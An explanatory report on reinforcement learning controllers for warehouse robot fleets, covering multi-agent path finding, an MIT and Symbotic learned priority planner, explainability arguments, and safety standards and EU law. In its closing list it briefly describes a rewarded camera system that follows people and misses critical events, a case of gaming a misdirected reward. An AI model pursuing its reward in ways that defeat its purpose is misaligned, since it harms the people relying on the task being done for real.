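# Explainability and operator trust in reinforcement learning controllers for warehouse robot fleets

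## Learned controllers in warehouse robot fleets

A warehouse robot fleet is a group of mobile robots, from a few dozen to a few thousand, that carry goods between shelves, picking stations and loading docks. Amazon, by its own account the world's largest operator of such robots, announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth and that its robots worked in more than 300 facilities. Shared software called the fleet controller assigns tasks, priorities or routes to the robots. Engineers have mostly written fleet controllers by hand, using rules and search algorithms, and adapting them to each new building takes a lot of work.

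Reinforcement learning (RL) is another way to create a controller. A computer tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts the controller to increase a numerical reward summed over time. The resulting controller often outperforms hand-written rules in simulation. In most current work, it is a neural network with a great many weights, and nobody can readily tell from the weights why it sent one robot ahead of another.

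### How a fleet is run

Task assignment determines which robot fetches which load and where it takes it. Path planning gives each robot a route and a timetable that keep it clear of the others. Local navigation runs on the robot itself, turning the route into wheel movements and correcting for slips and small delays. Emergency stopping is separate from these functions. A scanner, a bumper or a red button halts the robot when a person or an object comes too close, regardless of its route, and safety standards govern the design of the emergency stop.

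Symbotic, an American company that builds automated warehouses, runs more than 1,500 robots at a large site, with well over 100 on each storage level. In *The Bottleneck for Dense Storage Isn’t Robot Performance. It’s the Traffic*, its chief technology officer, Kuffner, describes the production software, which picks a storage place for each case, a robot to fetch it and a path for the robot. The software replans about every five seconds on hundreds of processor cores. It plans first for the robots whose cases have the most urgent shipping deadlines, then routes the other robots around them.

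Computer scientists call the routing part multi-agent path finding (MAPF). In the standard version, the warehouse is a grid, and at each time step a robot waits or moves to one of up to four neighbouring cells. A plan is valid if no robot enters an obstacle, no two robots occupy the same cell at the same time, and no two robots swap cells in one step. In *lifelong* MAPF, each robot gets a new goal as soon as it reaches the old one, and the aim is to maximise throughput, the number of goals the fleet reaches in a given time. Finding the best plan is NP-hard. In practice, exact methods become far too slow as the fleet grows, so working systems use good plans that they can compute quickly.

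### Reinforcement learning

An RL problem has a state (what the controller can observe), a set of actions, and a reward that arrives after each action. The policy is the learned rule that maps the state to an action. Li, Benosman and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control*, set up an example at Amazon, where machines label packages and release them onto conveyors. The state holds recent package counts and congestion readings. The action is how far to slow each labelling machine over the next 15 minutes. The reward weighs the backlog before the machines against the congestion after them. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total

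$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.6$ and 15-minute steps, nearly 90% of the total weight falls within the first hour.

The action value, or Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. An algorithm can learn it from records of single steps. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action that the policy would take next. A Q-value therefore combines all the expected rewards into one number. If waiting scores 8.2 and driving on scores 7.9, the controller waits, but the two numbers don't show which future jam caused the difference.

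An action that is better in the long run can look worse at the time. The best policy that Li and colleagues trained raised the estimated long-run reward by 23% over past practice but lowered the estimated immediate reward by 114%. Someone watching one decision at a time would have had good reason to think the policy was broken.

Training becomes harder when many robots learn together. Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, used simulators based on the customer warehouses of Dematic, an equipment maker. One layout has 1,276 item locations, 16 vehicles and 8 human pickers. A single policy that chose destinations for all 24 workers at once would face more than 10<sup>74</sup> combinations. Separate policies each have fewer options, but each worker's best move then depends on the others,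 whose behavior keeps changing as they train.

Krnjaic and colleagues use a manager network to assign each worker a zone. The worker's own network picks a location inside the zone, and an ordinary shortest-path algorithm plans the route. In the three larger layouts for human pickers, their strongest version beat the better of Dematic's two usual rules by 11 to 19%, though the simulated pickers always go where the policy sends them and real ones might not. One robot's move may depend on another robot at the far end of the building, which makes the move harder to explain afterwards.

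### The MIT and Symbotic system

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, gave RL a much narrower job. The team, from MIT and Symbotic, kept a classical method called prioritised planning, in which robots plan one after another and each treats the routes of those before it as moving obstacles. The method is fast, but everything hangs on the order. For 120 robots the number of possible orders has 199 digits. The learned network only proposes orders; it never moves a robot. A planning round goes like this:

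1. For every robot, the software computes the shortest path to its coming goals, as if the other robots did not exist. These paths are the network's whole input.
2. The network relates the points along each path to one another, and the paths of different robots at each moment. It then builds a priority order one robot at a time, by weighted random choice. In the main tests it produced five orders per round.
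3. The classical planner tries out each order. Where a robot finds no free route, the planner falls back on its shortest path and adds a penalty. The software keeps the order with the lowest sum of path lengths and penalties.
4. A repair routine inserts waits wherever two robots in the chosen plan would still collide.
5. The robots carry out the first 5 of the 20 planned steps, and the next round begins.

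In training, the reward after each round was

$$R=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(d_i+1000\,c_i+1000\,s_i\right)$$

for $N$ robots. Here $d_i$ is robot $i$'s average remaining distance to its goals, $c_i$ is 1 if the robot is due to stand still for the whole of the next five steps, and $s_i$ is 1 if the planner found no route for it. The discount factor was 0.99, so a jam a hundred decisions away still counts for more than a third of a jam now. Training for 120 robots took about four days on a single graphics processor.

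The repair routine guarantees that the simulated robots do not collide within the planned steps, whatever order the network proposes. A bad order can still delay them, sometimes indefinitely, as when robots in a ring each wait for the next one's cell. The routine is needed often: with 120 robots on the Symbotic-style map, 97% of rounds began with an order that left at least one robot without a route, compared with 99% for random orders.

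Throughput was on average 25% higher than with the same planner using random priority orders. The gain ranged from about 3% with 80 robots on a map modelled on an Amazon warehouse to about 80% with 120 robots on the Symbotic-style map when the planner could try only one priority order. The differences from established methods are smaller. The table gives the tasks completed per robot over 800 time steps, with five priority orders per round. WPPL won a 2023 robot-routing competition, and priority-based search looks for a good order by trial and backtracking.

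| Map and number of robots | Random orders | Learned orders | WPPL | Priority-based search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-style, 80 | 30.9 | 31.8 | 29.7 | 22.1 |
| Amazon-style, 100 | 25.9 | 28.8 | 26.6 | 4.9 |
| Amazon-style, 120 | 21.7 | 25.6 | 23.6 | 3.4 |
| Symbotic-style, 80 | 16.5 | 18.4 | 16.3 | 20.8 |
| Symbotic-style, 100 | 11.4 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Symbotic-style, 120 | 8.2 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 1.8 |

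Priority-based search does best in the least crowded Symbotic-style case, but its performance collapses in busier ones, largely because every method had only one second of computing time per round. Symbotic's production software has about five seconds and hundreds of cores, so the test may somewhat overstate the learned method's advantage, though the production software also has to plan for far more robots. When Zheng and colleagues let each method run with its own best number of robots and planning length, the learned method led its closest competitors by about 7% over WPPL and 6% over random orders on the Amazon-style map, and by about 4% over priority-based search on the Symbotic-style map. These figures are the most relevant to a warehouse that already has a decent planner. Gains of this size may still be worthwhile, since Zheng told MIT News, in *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot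 traffic running smoothly*, that even 2 or 3% has a huge impact in a giant warehouse. The same article also describes the 25% as a gain over traditional algorithms, but Zheng and colleagues calculated it against random orders alone.

All of this happened in simulation, with robots moving in lockstep and no people on the floor. MIT News described the system as "still far away from real-world deployment". No pilot seems to have followed. Kuffner, whose company paid for the research and supplied two of its authors, discusses the result as a simulation and mentions no trial on a working site.

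### What runs in real warehouses

As of October 2026, there seems to be no clear public example of an RL policy controlling a working warehouse fleet. Companies don't have to disclose such systems, so some may exist. RL does make dispatching decisions in other businesses, so the idea is not inherently unworkable. Krnjaic and colleagues cite Lyft, which has used RL to match drivers with riders.

Amazon's DeepFleet, a family of neural networks trained on the recorded movements of hundreds of thousands of Amazon robots, is the learned system closest to a warehouse fleet controller. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* reports that it helps assign tasks and steer robots around congestion, and that it has improved efficiency by 10%. Amazon's earlier announcement described the 10% as an expected gain, and neither source describes how the gain was measured.

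DeepFleet is easy to mistake for RL. According to *DeepFleet* (2025), the technical report from Amazon Robotics, the networks learn to forecast where robots will go, and the published tests score those forecasts. *DeepFleet* names RL only as one of several ways to adapt such a network to a task later. The reason for wanting a forecaster is mundane. In Logistics Matters' *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*, Amazon explains that simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing, since the fleet already spends all it has on its plans. (The headline is wrong about the language models, at least on the evidence of the technical report: the training data are robot movements.)

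A second live system controls individual robots. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's claim that its vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements, runs in live warehouses and has halved the human interventions caused by robots. The claim does not establish that RL was used in training.

The controllers that clearly use RL were not tested on a warehouse floor. *Omni-scale Learning-based Sequential Decision Framework for Order Fulfillment of Tote-handling Robotic Systems* (2026) covers 2,070 robots and 825 stations, all synthetic. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) uses a simulator that omits physical detail. Li and colleagues used real logs but never ran their policy on the conveyor. Their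 23% figure is an estimate from a second learned model, which predicts from old data what the new policy would have earned.

There is a gap between what RL achieves in simulators and what warehouses are known to run. The obstacles that Zheng and colleagues list for their own system are larger fleets, maps of a different size, random delays and the joint planning of tasks and routes. They do not list a lack of explanations, so opacity may not be the reason for the gap.

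### A robot at a junction

An invented scene makes the questions concrete. A warehouse runs a fleet on the MIT pattern, with learned priorities, a classical planner and a separate emergency stop on each robot. One robot, carrying a tote to a picking station, halts where its aisle meets a cross-aisle. A technician is kneeling by a shelf four metres away. The next aisle over, which is the other way to the station, is blocked by a fallen carton. The robot has now stood still for forty seconds, and an operator has to choose between restarting it, sending it another way and leaving it alone. (An operator here is anyone who supervises, restarts, repairs or works beside the robots on site, as distinct from the people who developed the software.)

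The robot may have stopped because its scanner detected the technician, or because the network ranked it low so that traffic diverted from the blocked aisle could clear the junction first. The repair routine may have inserted a wait, or the robot may be deadlocked in a ring of robots. These cases look identical to the operator but call for different responses. If the scanner stopped the robot, overriding it could injure someone. If the network ranked it low, sending it forward might only make a jam worse. If it is deadlocked, waiting is a mistake because the deadlock will never clear by itself.

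### The argument about opacity

A familiar argument runs from the opacity of learned controllers to a limit on their use, and then to a cure:

1. Nobody can say why a deep RL policy acts as it does.
2. A controller that nobody can explain can be neither shown safe nor trusted.
3. Learned controllers are therefore confined to non-critical tasks, where mistakes cost little.
4. Explanations would lift the limit.

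The argument sounds reasonable, and much of the work on explaining RL relies on some version of it, but each step can fail separately. The "nobody" in step 1 covers both a developer with full logs and an operator at the junction who has only forty seconds of standstill to go on, and their needs differ. Step 2 combines a claim about safety with one about trust. The emergency stop may protect the technician whether or not anyone understands the priority order, and an operator may trust an unsafe controller. Step 3 is a causal claim. The thin deployment record is consistent with it, but equally consistent with small gains over good planners and the ordinary difficulty of moving from a simulator to a building. Step 4 requires the most assumptions, namely that the explanation is true of the policy, that the operator acts better for having it, and that opacity was what held the controller back.

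## What it means for a learned policy to be opaque

A learned policy is opaque to a person who lacks a usable explanation of why it acts as it does. The same policy can be opaque to an operator and fairly clear to its developer, and either of them may be able to answer some questions about it but not others.

*Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of explaining why a man who lives near a waste incinerator has lung trouble. Someone who knows his address needs to hear that the smoke carries particles deep into the lungs, while someone who knows about incinerators needs only the address. Similarly, the operator at the junction can see the fallen carton but may not know that a low-ranked robot has to plan around all the others. A developer reading the logs in another city knows this and may only need to hear about the carton.

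How opaque a policy is depends as much on the question being asked as on the person asking it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) classifies methods by what they explain: a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. In a warehouse, an operator might ask what the controller generally does about a blocked aisle, how this morning's jam built up, or why a particular robot has stopped.

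Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that developers need an explanation of the controller's inner workings, while operators need to understand it well enough to estimate what it will do in new circumstances and so judge when to take over. Operators can do this without knowing how the controller computes its outputs.

### What opacity is not

Opacity is different from unpredictability and unreliability, though people often use "opaque" for those faults too. A rule that gives each load to a randomly chosen free robot is easy to understand, yet nobody can predict its choices. The MIT and Symbotic network also draws its priority orders partly at random, so even a complete account of it would not reveal the next order. A policy can also be reliable without being readable and keep traffic moving for years, while a two-line rule that everybody understands can regularly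 cause jams.

An opaque policy can still be part of a formally verified system, meaning one that has been mathematically proven to have a stated property. The MIT system's guarantee against collisions within the planned steps holds even for priority orders that nobody can explain.

Some writers count secrecy as a kind of opacity. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they are useful. With secrecy, somebody has an explanation but withholds it from outsiders. Symbotic's engineers, for example, can read production software that outsiders cannot. If a company published every weight of a neural network, the secrecy would be gone but most of the opacity would remain. Training courses can likewise address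 technical illiteracy. The argument about RL concerns the opacity that remains after disclosure and education, and Burrell's third category still combines two causes, the algorithm and the scale.

### Where the opacity comes from in RL

In a hand-written controller, a programmer can point to the line that lets urgent loads go first. A neural network with the same tendency encodes it across many weights, each of which also affects other decisions. As Vouros notes, even the engineers who built the system cannot read knowledge stored this way. RL can also work without a network. For a small problem, the algorithm can keep its action values in a table, and Saulières lists ten works that learn a decision tree directly and twelve that learn rules. Designers use networks when there are too many possible states and actions for a table.

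Delayed rewards add a difficulty that image classifiers do not have. The reason for labelling a photograph "forklift" is in the photograph, whereas the reason for a priority order lies in future traffic, which depends partly on the network's later orders. If a wait at the junction prevents a jam hundreds of steps later, nobody at the junction will see what the wait was for. Krajna and colleagues cite delayed rewards and the credit assignment problem (working out which earlier action earned a later reward) as reasons why few researchers had tackled explanation in RL.

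The reward may also differ from what its designers wanted. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the owners of a system often have no clear picture of what to optimise, and that training on one measure brings to light others that matter too. They recommend splitting the reward into its components,

$$r(s,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\alpha_j\,r_j(s,a)$$

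where $r_j$ is one component, such as travel time or energy use, and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. Developers can then report the total for each component separately, so that owners can see which compromises the policy makes.

The MIT reward shows why this helps. In a fleet of 120, one robot standing still adds a penalty of 1000/120, or about 8.3, equivalent to 8.3 extra units of remaining distance for every robot. Holding one robot back can therefore raise the reward if it shortens the others' journeys by more than that. Neither the formula nor the network's input includes shipping deadlines, so an operator who asks why an urgent tote is waiting assumes a goal that was never part of the training. The formula is short and public, but someone who knows only the warehouse's goals will misread the robots' behaviour.

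The remaining source of opacity is interaction between robots. A fleet of 120 has 7,140 pairs of robots, and any pair may compete for a cell. Under prioritised planning, moving one robot up the order changes the moving obstacles for every robot it overtakes, and their new routes affect the robots further down, so a robot may wait because of another that it never meets. If each robot has its own learned policy, one policy's choices may also be hard to understand without knowing the others'.

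### Three test cases

A learned policy can be easy to predict and still opaque in other ways. Suppose a network decides when robots go to charge, and thousands of times it has sent them off at close to 20% battery. Operators can easily predict what it will do next, which may well be all they want to know on an ordinary day. But they still can't say why it settled on 20%, or whether it would do the same with half the chargers out of order. The pattern may not hold under all conditions, and past observation alone doesn't show where it stops.

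Suppose a robot follows a short rule that it must stop if its scanner registers an object within a metre and a half. Dust on the scanner produces a false reading, and the robot halts in an empty aisle. The rule has given the wrong result, but it is not opaque. An operator who knows the rule can infer that the scanner registered something, see that the aisle is empty and suspect the scanner. If a network had stopped the robot, the operator would have to suspect the network as well. Explaining an action also requires the inputs, not just the rule. In this case, displaying the scanner reading would be enough, without any method for explaining AI.

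The hardest case for the usual view is a planner that involves no learning, has code anyone can read, and steers several hundred robots. Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022) used interviews and a questionnaire with experts for *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*. They describe the plans such software produces as overwhelming for humans to interpret, evaluate or improve, and attribute this to interactions between the robots and the size of real problems. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) likewise concerns planning problems that have a well-defined model but too many possible states for people to take in.

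Even a simple question about a plan can take a lot of computation to answer. Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2022), in *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding*, consider a supervisor who wants to check that a plan is free of collisions. The explanation is a series of pictures, each covering a stretch of time in which no two robots' paths cross. Finding a collision-free plan with a short enough series is NP-hard in the size of the environment, as well as in the number of robots. *Flexible and Explainable Solutions for Multi-Agent Path Finding Problems* (2021) describes a warehouse engineer who notices a robot waiting for a long time. The planner uses explicit logic, but the engineer still has to ask it why the robot is waiting. It might answer that the robot could wait less if it took a different route.

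Given full logs and enough time, the people who wrote a planner can presumably follow its decisions. They might find that robot 41 waited because robot 12 had already reserved the cell, that robot 12 was there because of robot 7, and so on for a few thousand steps. Each step is clear, but nobody can keep all of them in mind, certainly not during forty seconds at a junction.

### What learning adds to scale

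The MIT system combines a planner with a network, so the effects of learning can be separated from those of scale. If robot 41 waits, the planner's records can show that robot 12 came earlier in the order and took the cell, and that this order scored best of the five the network proposed. They can't show why the network tended to rank robot 12 above robot 41, because the only information they could contain about that is weights and probabilities.

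Learning makes a single ranking hard to explain, while the size of the fleet makes it hard to see how that ranking affects the other robots. If the network were replaced with a rule that the most urgent load goes first, anyone could explain why one load was ranked above another, but a resulting jam three aisles away would be as hard to trace as before. If the network were kept but the fleet were cut to three robots, the consequences of a ranking would be easy to follow, but the ranking itself would remain unexplained.

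The opacity of a learned policy and the difficulty of following a large fleet make each other worse. A ranking matters for its effect on future traffic, so a developer who wants to find the reason for it by experiment has to rerun the simulated fleet with the ranking changed, and more robots mean more to trace. Still, much of what operators might blame on RL would remain under hand-written rules. In a warehouse with hundreds of robots, following the whole fleet is probably the larger problem for operators, since they see robots and jams but never a ranking.

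### The claim that opacity keeps RL out of high-stakes work

If opacity keeps RL out of high-stakes work, there ought to be examples of controllers that it kept out. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain and DeepMind, set out in 2019 to explain why RL did so well in simulation and spread so slowly elsewhere. They listed nine challenges:

1. learning from fixed logs of an earlier controller
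2. learning on the real system from few samples
3. large, continuous ranges of states and actions
4. safety constraints
5. conditions that the controller cannot fully observe or that change over time
6. unclear or conflicting rewards
7. operators who want explainable policies
8. the need to compute actions in real time
9. delays in sensors, actuators or rewards

On explainability, they argue that the people who own and operate a system "need to be reassured about the controllers' intentions" and need to understand failures afterwards. That sounds right, but the works they cite here cover methods, such as translating a network into a readable program, and ways to test whether people understand a model. They cite no owner who rejected a controller for lack of an explanation. For most of the other challenges, they supply a formula or a change to a simulated humanoid robot. For explainability,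 they suggest asking people, perhaps crowd workers on Mechanical Turk, who don't decide whether a factory uses a controller.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also say that owners usually set a minimum level of performance, and that the first policy's performance often determines whether developers get access to the system at all. They cite no evidence for this either, but it fits the slow uptake equally well. Unclear rewards and long delays, also on their list, are themselves obstacles and make a policy harder to explain. Opacity and slow uptake could therefore go together even if no owner had ever asked for an explanation.

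Later surveys put the claim more strongly. Krajna and colleagues call the lack of transparency "a key obstacle" to the wider use of AI in safety-critical applications, but cite no source. They also write that only explainability can achieve trust, citing an earlier review, although most people who trust a lift could not explain its controller. Vouros bases the case on European ethical guidelines and a report by a US national commission, which set out what AI systems ought to provide. An ethical guideline is weak evidence that opacity is a barrier to using AI, though a binding rule that required explanations could make it one.

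Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state that opacity "poses significant barriers to adoption" in high-stakes applications and makes deep RL unsuitable for healthcare, driving and financial risk assessment. They support neither statement with a citation or a case. They conclude that effective explanations can significantly enhance trust and debugging in real-world deployments, but none of the user studies they describe took place in a deployment. In one, 31 students answered a survey about Atari games, and in another, participants completed a questionnaire about recorded game play.

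Cheng and colleagues have better evidence on debugging. Several of the methods they review identify the decisive moments in an agent's behaviour and use them to correct or retrain it, with gains in games and simulated tasks. This helps developers, but it does not show that operators or owners would accept a controller they had previously refused. Cheng and colleagues also report a risk for high-stakes work. An attacker who uses explanations to find the critical moments can substantially reduce an agent's reward by interfering at only 10% of time steps.

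Saulières counted 238 papers squarely within explainable RL, published up to 2024, and found that only 55 included a user study of their method. Even a successful user study would not settle whether opacity holds back adoption, because adoption depends on what owners and regulators decide. The surveys assume that it does, and they may be right. Better evidence would be a company that shelved a well-performing policy because nobody could explain it, or a readable controller that won approval where an equally good network had failed. The surveys cite no example of either where they make the claim.

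## Safety-critical functions and where learned policies are allowed

If a standard or law required explanations, opaque RL policies could not be used for the functions it covered, regardless of what owners and operators thought. The rules that might require them are the standards for safety-related control systems and mobile robots and, in Europe, the laws on machinery and AI. Most of these rules rely on the concept of a safety function.

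A safety function is one whose failure can directly raise the risk of injury, such as stopping for a person. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines it more formally as a function that is meant to bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469 : 2024* (2024) reproduces this definition. It is the Indian edition, with identical text, of a technical report on AI from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. For a warehouse robot, the hazardous event might be driving into a person, and the safe state is standing still.

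This simple safe state is a great advantage. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, an opinion article in the trade press, points out that a wheeled robot that loses power stops and stays stopped, whereas a two-legged one falls over wherever it is.

### Failure rates and safety levels

Engineers call a failure dangerous if it leaves a safety function unable to act when needed. A scanner that stops detecting obstacles without anyone noticing has failed dangerously, whereas one that halts the robot for no reason is a nuisance. For functions in frequent or continuous use, safety targets limit the number of dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508 groups these targets into safety integrity levels (SIL), and ISO 13849, which covers machine controls, groups them into performance levels (PL).

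| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-4</sup> | a | none |
| 3 × 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> | b | SIL 1 |
| 10<sup>-6</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | c | SIL 1 |
| 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> | d | SIL 2 |
| 10<sup>-8</sup> to 10<sup>-7</sup> | e | SIL 3 |

Designers choose a level based on how severe the injury could be, how often people come near the hazard and whether they could get out of the way. The higher levels also require circuit features such as duplicate channels and self-tests.

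Manufacturers commonly build the person-detection function of a mobile robot to PL d. A fleet of 1,500 robots running around the clock accumulates about 13 million robot-hours a year, so at PL d it could have one to thirteen dangerous failures a year. Most would hurt nobody, because an injury also requires a person to be in the robot's way before anyone finds the fault. A warehouse can accept far more frequent failures in a component whose failures only cause delays, such as the MIT and Symbotic network, whose priority orderings often left a robot without a route.

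The hourly figures suit parts that wear out or break at random. Programming mistakes cause systematic failures, which recur under the same conditions. TR 5469 notes that attention shifted to such failures as software took over safety functions. Engineers guard against them by writing a specification, matching each known risk to a countermeasure and testing each countermeasure separately. This doesn't work well for a trained network, because its training data take the place of the specification. If developers add examples to make a network stop for kneeling people, they may also change how it responds to standing people, and they cannot isolate the effect of either set of examples.

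### Scanners, stop circuits and fleet software

Warehouse robots mostly avoid this difficulty by leaving the safety function to a simpler system. In the usual design, a certified laser scanner monitors a zone around the robot. When anything enters the zone, a separate safety circuit cuts the drive power and applies the brakes, whatever speed the navigation computer commands. The fleet software can slow or redirect a robot, but it cannot override the scanner. The motors run only while the circuit receives a steady signal, so a cut cable also stops the robot.

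Sites can also keep people and robots apart. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reports that many of Amazon's mobile robots work inside restricted areas, while a newer model, Proteus, shares the floor with people. Fences, and gates that stop the robots when someone opens them, provide much of the protection around a restricted area.

EHS Today argues that this separation should be permanent because a learned system may behave unpredictably in unusual situations, and because it may reach a conclusion nobody can explain afterwards. It recommends a safety layer with "defined, verifiable logic" that still stops the robot when the navigation system misreads its surroundings or fails. Of the two problems, only unpredictability affects whether the robot stops in time. Explaining an accident afterwards may help prevent the next one.

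At the junction in the hypothetical warehouse, the safety circuit would stop the robot before it reached the kneeling technician, whatever priority the network had given the robot. A site can therefore use an opaque policy to set priorities without first explaining it.

### Standards for mobile robots and for AI

Different standards cover different parts of a robotic warehouse. ISO 3691-4 sets safety requirements for driverless industrial trucks and the means of verifying them. Its scope explicitly includes autonomous mobile robots (ISO, 2023). The 2023 edition replaced a first edition with the same purpose (ISO, 2020). ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robot arms and the cells they work in, so it is relevant where robots pick up goods as well as carry them.

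R15.08 is the American standard for industrial mobile robots, from ANSI, the national standards body, and A3, an automation trade association. According to EHS Today, Part 2 requires a risk assessment of the specific site before installation. The article suggests checking for problems such as potholes, overhead obstructions and tight passages, and warns that a checklist made for a new building is worthless in a 40-year-old one.

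According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards as of 2024 did not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbade it. TR 5469 is guidance and imposes no requirements. Its most useful part is an example classification of AI by what it does. The table shows this classification, with invented warehouse cases in the last column.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Warehouse case |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in a safety-related system | A network decides whether to stop for a person |
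| A2 | Works in a safety-related system without making its decisions | A network checks the scanner for dust |
| B1, B2 | Helps only with development | An offline tool proposes test cases |
| C | Affects a safety function indirectly | A fleet controller changes how often scanners have to stop robots |
| D | Has no effect on a safety function, because engineers have isolated it | A traffic forecaster has no connection to the robots |

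TR 5469 also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, and for Class II when supplemented with additional methods of design and testing. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. Deep learning models generally belong in Class II or III.

At usage levels A to C, Class III technology has no recognised route to acceptance, and any learning has to finish during development. At level D, the ordinary safety concepts apply to the rest of the system, and the AI may be of any class and may keep learning in operation. An RL policy that keeps adjusting itself on site therefore fits only level D.

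A learned fleet controller will often belong at level C, even though it has no part in stopping robots for people. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate, which is how often a safety system has to act. A controller that routes more robots past the picking stations raises that rate. The case for level D is stronger in a fenced area that people rarely enter. Classifying controllers only as "critical" or "non-critical" leaves out the middle category, level C.

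ISO/IEC is developing TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469 that will set requirements, which TR 5469 does not. It covers the same three topics: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a development tool. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as applying to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning. Part 3, on examples of application, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

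### European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest technical duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment before sale. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, redefined "safety component". A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or service efficiency do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

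A learned priority network therefore seems to fall outside the definition as long as its worst possible order only delays robots. If a manufacturer removed the independent stop circuit and relied on the network to keep robots away from people, the same network would meet it. At this stage, the classification depends on the network's purpose and the consequences of its failure, not on whether anyone can explain its decisions.

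The Omnibus also moved most of the duties for AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect humans as examples of AI that affects safety. Manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments under the two laws. The European Commission still has to write the AI Act's requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and EUROGIP cautions that their effect will depend on what it writes.

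As of October 2026, these are the main dates:

- **27 July 2026:** the Omnibus entered into force.
- **20 January 2027:** the Machinery Regulation applies, replacing a directive from 2006.
- **2 December 2027:** the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment.
- **2 August 2028:** the high-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products, and the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation must apply by the same date.

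The Machinery Regulation already requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* identifies "self-evolving" systems as the crucial category. A network that keeps learning on site clearly fits that description, but the wording is less clear about a network whose training ended before delivery. The requirement covers only components that carry out safety functions, so it would not apply to a network that only ranks robots.

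### Explanations and evidence

The standards and laws give explanations some weight. TR 5469 treats a lack of explainability as a risk factor and recommends asking whether the available information is correct, complete and understandable to the person who needs it, who might be a developer, a first responder or a bystander. But it accepts that demanding a sufficient explanation of decision-making from every Class II system is currently impractical, and it still describes ways to use such systems in safety functions.

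TR 5469 outlines two approaches to verifying a learned model. In the first, analysts extract from the model a readable account of how it will behave. If they succeeded completely, the model could count as Class I and go through the ordinary procedures. In the second, they collect evidence from how developers built and tested the model. They check that the test data include every hazardous situation identified beforehand, with enough variety in each, and that small changes to an input do not disrupt the result. TR 5469 describes the first approach as generally more difficult and focuses mostly on the second.

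This supports part of the argument about opacity. With ordinary software, an assessor can trace a decision back through the code and design tests to match its structure. Opacity prevents both, so the remaining evidence is harder to obtain and less conclusive. Here, developers and assessors need the missing explanation. A message telling the operator that a robot is waiting for traffic to clear would not move the underlying network from Class III to Class II, even if the operator found it helpful.

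A partial explanation may not help an assessor much either. Heat maps can show which parts of a network contributed to a decision, but TR 5469 warns that an explanation of some layers cannot justify a safety claim, because unexplained processing in other layers may invalidate it. Even decision trees, which people usually find readable, quickly become too complex to follow in real applications.

RL has problems of its own in a safety function, and a better explanation would solve few of them:

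- **No answer key.** Testers need a reliable way to tell whether an output is right. For stopping, they can check whether a person was in the way. For a priority order among 120 robots, nobody knows the right answer. TR 5469 names RL as a case where engineers have difficulty constructing such a check. One of its suggestions is to redesign the system so that the AI no longer influences the risk directly, which moves it to level C.
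- **Misdirected rewards.** A policy can earn a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. In TR 5469's example, a camera system rewarded for detecting people follows them around and misses critical events elsewhere.
- **Exploration.** Trying out actions at random on a live process is dangerous, but if the designers forbid unsafe actions during training, the policy learns less about what makes them unsafe.

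An explanation might reveal the camera's bad habit, but it would not supply the missing answer key or make random trials safe.

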